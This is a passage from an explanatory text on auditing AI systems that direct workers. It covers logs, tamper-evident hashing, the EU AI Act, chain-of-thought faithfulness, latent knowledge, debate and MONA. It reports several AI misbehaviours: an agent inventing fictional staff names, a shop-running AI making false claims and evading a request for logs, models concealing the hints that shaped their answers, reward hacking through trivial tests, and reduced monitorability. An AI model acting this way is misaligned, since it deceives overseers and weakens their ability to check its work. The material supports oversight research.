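Most software logs stop when a message leaves the software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for one AI agent passing a task to another. The record has fields for the time, the two agents, the task, the larger job it belongs to, the permissions, the duration in milliseconds, and whether the task succeeded, but none for a person who receives an instruction. If a system used this format to log a message telling a caretaker to shred documents, the log might show "completed" as soon as the message went out, hours before the caretaker shredded anything.

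A "done" button on the caretaker's phone would help, but it would show only that someone had pressed it. People may press it early to stop the reminders, or do the job differently from how the system described it. They may also ask a colleague in the corridor instead of the system. The conversations about lateness at Andon Market left no trace in Luna's records for this reason.

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes a workflow record with more detail about human involvement: where people can review, override or escalate an agent's work, which actions the agent took without approval, and how much effort people spent on checking and repairs. Employers would supplement this record with evidence from employees. An auditor of a system that directs people would need such evidence too, perhaps interviews, photographs of finished work, or the operator's own notes.

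### Five conditions for a reliable audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on something an AI agent did. They identify five conditions:

- **Action recoverability:** the record includes the agent's relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also includes the surrounding stages, such as failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers.
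- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can work out from the record whether the agent broke a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the auditor can trace an action back to whoever or whatever set it in motion.
- **Evidence integrity:** nobody could have changed the record without leaving signs of it.

They measure most of these by coverage, the share of events that the log includes, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary information in each entry. They use both because a log can include nearly every event and still lack most of the necessary information. Suppose a directing system sends ten instructions in a shift and its log includes nine of them. The log's coverage is 90%. But if each entry contains only the wording, the time and the recipient, it supplies two of the seven items in the table above, so the log's fidelity is about 29%.

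A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval before anyone destroys documents, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody could then tell from the log, however long, whether the system had followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, to distinguish it from compliance and violation. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, so it would not cover a rule against frightening the tenants.

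The framework includes people mainly as users who give an agent a task or reviewers who approve an action. A directing system also gives instructions to a person, who, unlike a database, can misunderstand, question or refuse them. The record of an instruction should include any misunderstanding, question or refusal.

### What the tests measured

Three kinds of mechanism can help meet the five conditions. Detection inspects the code before anyone uses the system, but can't show what the system will later do. Enforcement intercepts each action as it happens, checks it against the rules and records it. Recovery reconstructs events afterwards from surviving evidence, but can't restore details that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues argue that a reliable audit needs all three, and they report testing one tool of each kind, all of which they had helped develop.

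The detection tool scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects for known security weaknesses. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. A record is less trustworthy if the system that makes it is insecure, but the scan did not count missing records. Some of the findings are probably false alarms, since only 134 were in the detection tool's highest confidence group. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

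One enforcement tool sits between a language model and the tools the model uses, and it can allow an action, block it, or hold it for a human reviewer. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. This is good evidence that the delay doesn't justify failing to record what software does. But the tool recorded only which component acted and in which session, not the earlier steps in the chain of delegation.

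The delay also doesn't include any time an operator would spend on record-keeping. A warehouse picker who had to spend 30 seconds answering a question after each of 200 instructions would lose 100 minutes of the shift. A scanner that records each item automatically would save most of that time, but few jobs produce evidence so easily.

The recovery test dealt with missing logs, using a method that slightly changes an agent's choice of words according to a secret key. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text, which an auditor with the keys can use to estimate which agent wrote each part of a document. In groups of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82–87% of the word fragments. In a harder test, with all identifying information removed, it identified the right agent in only 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method works only if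 someone has set up the agents to leave this pattern beforehand. It might show which agent worded an instruction, but not whether the operator read it or what they did next.

None of the three tests involved a person carrying out a system's instructions. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not completely audited a single working system and that all their evidence comes from open-source projects. They have shown that recording the software's side is practical, but it remains largely unknown how well anyone can record the operator's side.

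### How a tamper-evident log works

A record is weak evidence if the company under investigation could have edited it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and a different text almost certainly has a different one. Each log entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and the software calculates the new entry's fingerprint from both its text and that earlier fingerprint.

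A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry's fingerprint is three times the previous fingerprint plus the number of letters in the entry's text. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sent | 0 | 3 × 0 + 15 | 15 |
| 2 | No approval sought | 15 | 3 × 15 + 16 | 61 |
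| 3 | Papers shredded | 61 | 3 × 61 + 14 | 197 |

Suppose the company later changes entry 2 to "Manager approved". The new text has 15 letters, so the fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 60. Entry 3 still contains 61, and anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the two numbers don't match. To hide the change, the company would have to put 60 into entry 3 as well, and the final fingerprint would then be 194 instead of 197.

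A computer can rewrite even a long chain quickly, so the method works only if somebody outside the company has a copy of a later fingerprint. If the caretaker had received the number 197 on the day, they could prove that the company's new version was not the original. The directing system could send such a receipt after every job.

The toy fingerprint is easy to defeat. Changing the text to "Director approved" would go unnoticed, because it has 16 letters, like the original. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Logs may also carry a digital signature, which lets an outsider verify who issued them. Signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

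Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang built a system that combines the fingerprints of log entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of 10,000, the system needs to supply only 14 other fingerprints, a total of 448 bytes. As Zhang acknowledges, someone with full control of the computer could still rebuild the log, so the system also needs a copy of that single fingerprint stored outside the computer.

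Zhang focuses on the people an agent works for, but an operator who may have to answer for an instruction has at least as good a claim to a record of it. The tree of fingerprints would suit operators well because they could check that the log contained their own instructions without reading anyone else's.

Fingerprints cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the software had originally written "Director approved" falsely, the chain would have preserved that entry.

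### Four permitted jobs and no fire protection

Good records are especially important when each operator sees only part of a plan. Suppose a directing system arranges maintenance for an office building, where the rules allow any one fire protection measure to be out of use for up to eight hours. It sends four contractors to do the following work on a Friday.

| Contractor | Job | Protection out of use |
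|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Replace the battery in the fire alarm | 13:00–16:00 |
| Plumber | Repair a sprinkler pipe | 14:00–17:00 |
| Carpenter | Repair and rehang the fire doors | 12:00–15:30 |
| Safety firm | Take the extinguishers away for testing | 10:00–18:00 |

Each job is allowed, and each contractor does it properly. But from 14:00 to 15:30 the building has no working alarm, sprinklers, fire doors or extinguishers. The contractors work for different firms with their own job numbers, so none of their records would reveal the problem.

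If the system labels every instruction with its plan's number, an auditor can search for that number and find all four jobs. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has such a field. But if the plumber's job belonged to a separate plan for leaks, a search for the maintenance plan would miss it. The building's identifier would connect all four jobs either way, as long as each record also gave the times when the protection was out of use.

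Those times need to come from the operators, because work doesn't always follow the schedule. If the carpenter had put the doors back at 13:45, the building would never have been without any protection. If the plumber had started at 13:00, it would have had none for two and a half hours.

Suppose the plumber's instruction was the last of the four and went out at 9:00 on Thursday. A program that compared planned jobs by building could have stopped it before it went out. Someone who noticed the overlap later on Thursday could still have postponed a job, since the dangerous period did not begin until 14:00 on Friday. Even at 14:30 on Friday, a phone call might have brought the extinguishers back. After a fire, the shared identifier would only help explain what had happened.

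A delay like this occurred in OpenAI's incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

As with the roof fire, the deployer could have seen the danger but the contractors could not. If each firm had used its own directing system, however, perhaps nobody would have had all the records. Nian and colleagues list combining partial records from several organisations as an unsolved research problem.

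### Luna's reply to a request for logs

People can mistake a system's description of its own work for a record of that work. When sceptics wanted logs from Andon Market, Luna agreed that transparency was important but replaced their request with a different question: "does Luna own the outcomes?"

Even a sincere yes to that question wouldn't establish who had decided what. For an order of greeting cards, an auditor would want the date, the amount, any earlier messages from Andon Labs, and the name of anyone who could have cancelled it. Luna had access to purchasing data and could have given some of these details, so the reply was at least partly evasive. But Luna may have lacked information about what people at the company were doing, such as changing the text that guided it, so the company was in a better position to answer.

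Luna also sometimes made false statements about itself. It told Sherwood News that it owned the shop, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the lease, although the founders had signed it.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a clearer case from its vending machines. Someone from the company asked an agent who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a nonexistent pricing team whose process was "documented and audited regularly". When the person asked for names, the agent noted in its logged reasoning that it had none, then made up four. Anyone who read only its answer would have seen a list of staff with job titles, but the log showed how the agent had invented them. Recorded reasoning isn't always this revealing, and its accuracy needs separate testing.

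Even a company with complete logs may be unable to read them all. Andon Labs staff could check almost every customer conversation, but not everything the agents wrote to one another or to themselves. The company therefore had other language models look for problems in short, overlapping extracts of the logs. These models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was being truthful, so the company also had a model occasionally review longer parts of the history.

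### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. High-risk systems include those that assign tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Many systems that direct workers would probably qualify, though one that offered errands to whoever was nearest might not.

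*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. *Article 19* requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. Six months may be too short in the caretaker's case if the dispute over the papers begins a year later.

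Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. For other systems, the article doesn't explicitly require the log to identify an operator or include the operator's questions and the replies. It does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a system that instructs people must record who received each instruction. Until a regulator or court decides this, a deployer might comply with a log that records little about the operators or what they said.

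The definitions accompanying *Article 12* also exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties. Someone who uses an AI agent to hire a stranger for a private errand would therefore have no duty under the Act to keep the agent's logs.

The provider and the deployer normally keep the logs. A regulator can demand access to the provider's logs if it gives its reasons, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 give no such right to operators, injured people or journalists. European data protection law lets operators request personal data about themselves, which might include the instructions they received. But the plumber could not use that right to obtain the electrician's instructions, and would still not learn that the building had been without protection.

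### Whether the records would become surveillance

A detailed record of an instruction also contains information about the person who carried it out. The times at which operators open messages and finish jobs show how fast they work, and their questions may show who is struggling or disagrees with the plan. An employer could use this information against the operators. Luna already monitored its staff through the shop's security cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, counts this surveillance among the actual harms in the case.

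Surveillance can also make the record less useful. Operators who expect their questions to count against them will ask fewer, and the log will seem to show that everyone understood and agreed. In the decision model described earlier, fear of a bad rating could easily raise the downside of asking from 5 to more than 40, above which the operator does better to comply without asking. The deployer would then lose a chance to catch a harmful instruction.

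Operators still have a strong interest in some record, because without one a caretaker who asked a sensible question and got a false answer might be unable to prove it. The objection is therefore a good reason for deployers to limit the record, but not to abandon it. An auditor of the four maintenance jobs needs to know when the plumber closed and reopened the sprinkler valve, but not how long the plumber spent at lunch or where they walked.

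Who can read the record matters as much as what it contains. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that only an independent supervisor see the names of people who object to a decision, so that junior staff could object without being punished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes combining secure internal logs with a simpler ledger that lets users check what an agent has done. Operators could have a similar ledger of their own instructions, questions and replies. The internal logs may contain sensitive information, so they would need protection from both intruders and curious managers.

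Aviation offers a partial precedent. Cockpit microphones record pilots at work, but international rules restrict the use of those recordings outside safety investigations. Technical methods such as removing names can also help protect privacy, although Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which methods do so while keeping enough detail for an audit. In a shop with three employees, the time of a message may identify who sent it. There, operators would be better protected by a rule that prevents the employer from using their questions in ratings or dismissals, and a log of who opened the records would help an auditor check that the employer obeyed the rule.

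## Checking the system's reasons and plans before acting

A good record shows the reason a directing system gave for an instruction, but people usually read it after the work is done. Someone who wants to stop a bad instruction has to judge the reason before anyone acts on it. That judgment can fail because the stated reason may not be what produced the instruction, or because the person may be unable to tell whether the plan is good even when the reason is accurate.

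Suppose a system tells a caretaker to run a pump in the cellar every night, explaining that this will lower the groundwater and dry out the walls. If the system chose the pump because a supplier's email recommended it, the explanation is unfaithful. But even a faithful explanation may leave the caretaker unaware that the house next door stands on wooden piles, which can rot once the water around them drops.

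### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to produce a lot of this text are called reasoning models. Much of the computation behind each word never appears in the chain of thought, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. That computation is hard to inspect directly, so researchers usually test whether the chain of thought is faithful by looking for behaviour that the written steps don't explain.

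Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. For example, a hint could be an answer suggested by the user or a visual pattern that marked one option. If a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. According to Young (2026), whose *Lie to Me* describes the design and repeats it with other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily faithful.

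Training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. This is a bad sign for directing systems that developers train on results such as profit, because the training may reward a system for using a shortcut but not for disclosing it.

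Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions each, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to every model, and a deployer needs to know the figure for the one it uses.

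Operators normally see only the final message, which may be much less informative than the chain of thought. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since final answers are shorter and leave most things out. The measurements are also uncertain, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. This is partly because it is hard to tell when mentioning a hint amounts to admitting that it decided the answer.

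*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions, with no artificial hints planted in them. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

These rates determine how much a manager can learn from an explanation that shows nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of a system's instructions rest on improper grounds, and the manager reads the reasoning behind one instruction and finds no problem. If the reasoning reveals improper grounds 89.9% of the time, the probability that this instruction rests on them falls from 10% to about 1%. If it reveals them 39.7% of the time, the probability falls only to about 6%. For an operator who relies on a final message that reveals them 28.6% of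 the time, it falls to about 7%. The rates for workplace instructions could be quite different from those for exam questions, and nobody seems to have measured them.

Newer models may be harder to judge in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to tell from its written reasoning what it is doing. Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness, since reasoning can omit a lot and still reveal what matters. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

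OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Astra may therefore be better behaved but harder to check. Finding no bad reason in Astra's chain of thought is weaker evidence that it had none than the same finding would be for Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

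Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, so that the model can do more of its work without written steps. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

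A deployer can test a stated reason without reading the chain of thought, by changing the information the reason relies on and running the system again. If the property company deletes the damp readings and the system still orders the pump, damp was probably not the deciding reason. The supplier's email probably was the deciding reason if the system no longer orders the pump once the email is deleted. The caretaker cannot run this test, and even the company can test only the influences it thinks of.

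### Plans that people cannot check

Faithful reasons might still not help people judge the plans of very capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an especially pessimistic case for this in 2022. His essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. The relevant part of his argument goes roughly as follows:

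1. A system more capable than people in some domain considers options that they would not, so they cannot check all of those options or foresee everything its choice will lead to.
2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from the output alone whether the consequences will be good.
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves relies on something they did not know, if only the fact that this sequence of actions leads to this result.
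4. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. If they could, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain.

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with what he called pivotal acts, single actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. He concluded that no plan for such an act could be both powerful enough to work and simple enough for people to check beforehand. He compared such a plan to the design of an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

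In one of the essay's scenarios, an AI bribes or persuades a human operator, who does not know it is an AI, to carry out one laboratory step of a plan that kills everyone. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a century of work and unlimited attempts, but that a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody to try again.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because checking a plan can be much easier than finding it. A system might find a timetable for 300 repairs that no human planner could have produced. Without knowing how the system found it, a clerk could still confirm that no two jobs would disable the alarm and the sprinklers at the same time. But the clerk can check only for dangers that somebody has listed, and Yudkowsky's argument is about unlisted ones. His argument is much more convincing for a plan that depends on unknown chemistry than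 for instructions about stocking a shop.

### Getting at what the system knows

A system may have information that its overseers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the sequence whose video the model scores highest.

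One sequence of actions might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The two videos look the same, but to predict the second correctly, the system must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could get an honest answer about whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

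The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions using the system's calculations. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer, and must hope it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the system's information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

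The table shows how the idea applies to the damp cellar, with a moisture sensor in place of the camera. The wall is wet in both cases.

| Case | What an inspector would notice | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, used in training | A dry reading, and a heater next to the sensor | "The wall is wet" | "The wall is wet" |
| Hard, met later | A dry reading, but not the hidden hot pipe that keeps only the sensor dry | "The wall is wet" | "The wall is dry" |

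The two reporters give identical answers to every easy question, so the training cannot distinguish them. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes. A caretaker who asked the human simulator about the wall would get a false answer even though the system had the true one and nobody had meant to build a deceptive system.

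According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The center's later review of proposed solutions, *ELK prize results*, discusses a proposal to favor reporters, models trained to answer questions about what the AI knows, whose answers vary more. The rationale is that a reporter that directly translates the AI's knowledge responds to facts that the camera misses. But a reporter could also use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, and its answers would then vary a lot without being any more honest.

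The center deliberately looks for the worst case, so counterexamples like this show that a training method could fail, not that it usually would. Some experiments are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple statistical tests of the models' internal activity, called probes, could usually recover the correct answer even when a model's output was wrong. But the researchers had created the errors and had the correct answers for comparison, and nobody has those for a plan that is beyond human understanding.

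### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

Developers could also train systems to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a large model solely to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems. It became more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with the model's solutions from before the training.

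In their alternative, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores them. Two conditions define success. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1.

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover h always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, so c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
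- **Soundness:** no prover s of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted, so whenever c(x, s(x)) = 0, v(x, s(x)) = 0 as well.

Real models can only approximate these conditions. In each round of training, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then rewarded for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains partly on these new solutions, so it learns to detect the prover's most recent misleading ones.

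Over several rounds of training, the verifiers became harder to fool, even when they had only about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. People could check the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and many more of them were right. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although the pilot study that measured this had design flaws.

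The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate the solver's solutions into a form that is easier to check. This made the solutions more legible without harming accuracy, but no study has yet measured the improvement with human checkers.

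Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of how the model reasoned. If a person can fully verify an answer, it doesn't matter whether the written steps are the ones that produced it. The clerk with the repair timetable can verify it this way. However, the method needs training problems with known answers, and the question of whether lowering the groundwater was wise doesn't have one.

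People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this with two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But if the caretaker misreads the same gauge each time, the checks are not independent and repeating them adds little.

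### Debate before a human judge

Researchers call it consultancy when an operator has to decide whether to accept one system's answer. In a debate, two AI systems instead argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

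Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements as part of a study with 507 human participants, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

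Debate improved accuracy modestly. The researchers ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have come from people abandoning wrong beliefs without learning which answer was right. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample.

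Earlier experiments had similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser made them 1.3% worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Real directing systems are probably right much more than half the time, so operators who simply obey them would do better than the participants in these studies. The results are still worrying because they suggest that people have trouble recognising the rare bad instruction when they hear only one side of the argument.

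An AI judge would save time but is less reliable than a human one. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though this drop could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges showed no clear benefit.

Debate may also become less effective as the systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared it with three other oversight games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. The simple form of debate in *Scaling Laws* assumes that both sides try to win. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems would coordinate with each other instead.

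In a workplace, debate suits plans better than individual instructions. Each debate in the Carro study could run to 600 words, which is too much to read before moving a box but reasonable for a manager deciding whether to lower the groundwater under a street. An opposing system might point out that the building next door stands on wooden piles, which can rot if the groundwater drops.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can approve

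Some bad plans arise because training rewards them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Reward hacking happens when the system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes the system short-sighted about its future rewards and relies on an overseer for foresight.

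Suppose the system is in situation sᵢ and must choose action aᵢ. The two methods train it to maximise different quantities:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], where the sum covers every later step j. The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the expected total of later rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give distant rewards less weight.
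- **MONA:** rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ). Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help later.

For example, a directing system might write the checklist for inspecting a repair and then tell an operator to do the repair. A checklist with only easy items makes a good inspection result more likely. The table uses invented rewards and sets γ to 1.

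| First step | Reward now, with approval | Expected reward later | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy checklist | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checklist because it leads to more reward later. MONA doesn't count that later reward towards the first choice, so it favours the thorough checklist as long as the overseer thinks the easy one is even slightly less useful. The overseer doesn't need to notice that the easy checklist is a trick.

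Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, and another model rewarded it if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA version earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, although both versions received the same feedback at each step.

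In another of their experiments, models made decisions on loan applications and had to ignore the applicant's nationality. After ordinary training, a model's summaries did not mention nationality, but its decisions still changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality. Training can therefore affect whether stated reasons are faithful as well as whether plans are safe.

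MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned the right outputs. The system also has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is, so each step has to be small enough to evaluate. But an overseer who approved the four office repairs one at a time, without comparing their dates, would still have missed the danger, as the contractors did.

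The overseer must also base approval on a prediction of how an action will turn out. When the researchers based approval on the results another model achieved by continuing from the same point, the reward hacking returned. MONA only changes what a system learns, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular instruction is sound. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, for which they would improve monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to follow.

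### What checkable plans cost

Requiring plans that people can check rules out some good plans. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. After the game, they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve the move in advance would probably have refused, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

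Go has an exact definition of winning, so the result could show that the move was good. Success is harder to measure for a plan in the real world. A baffling plan that scores well may be a discovery, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and people cannot always tell which. If a sound plan gains 100 and a harmful one loses 5,000, as assumed earlier, a plan that nobody can check is worth carrying out only if the probability of harm is below about 2%. It is hard to justify such a low estimate without understanding the plan.

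When people can repeat a task safely, they can rely on trials instead of understanding the system's reasons. A shop can let a system arrange the shelves in a way that nobody can explain, compare the sales, and change them back. The property company couldn't restore the neighbour's piles after a failed trial, so it would do better to insist on a plan that an engineer can check, even if the walls take longer to dry.

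Competition makes it harder to keep checking a system's plans before acting on them. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding systems that choose plans for their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. They worried that if such systems proved very effective, people would have strong incentives to build them, and someone might use them despite the risks.

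## Whether people question instructions from machines

Most of the checks described so far suit a manager or an engineer with time to use them. An operator often has only the instruction itself, but may be the last person who can stop it from being carried out. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how readily people question machines, first with robots and more recently with language models.

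### Robots in charge

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during a staged fire. Each participant first watched the robot perform an ordinary task, and half of them saw it navigate badly. Minutes later, the researchers used artificial smoke and fire alarms to simulate the emergency, and all 26 participants followed the robot.

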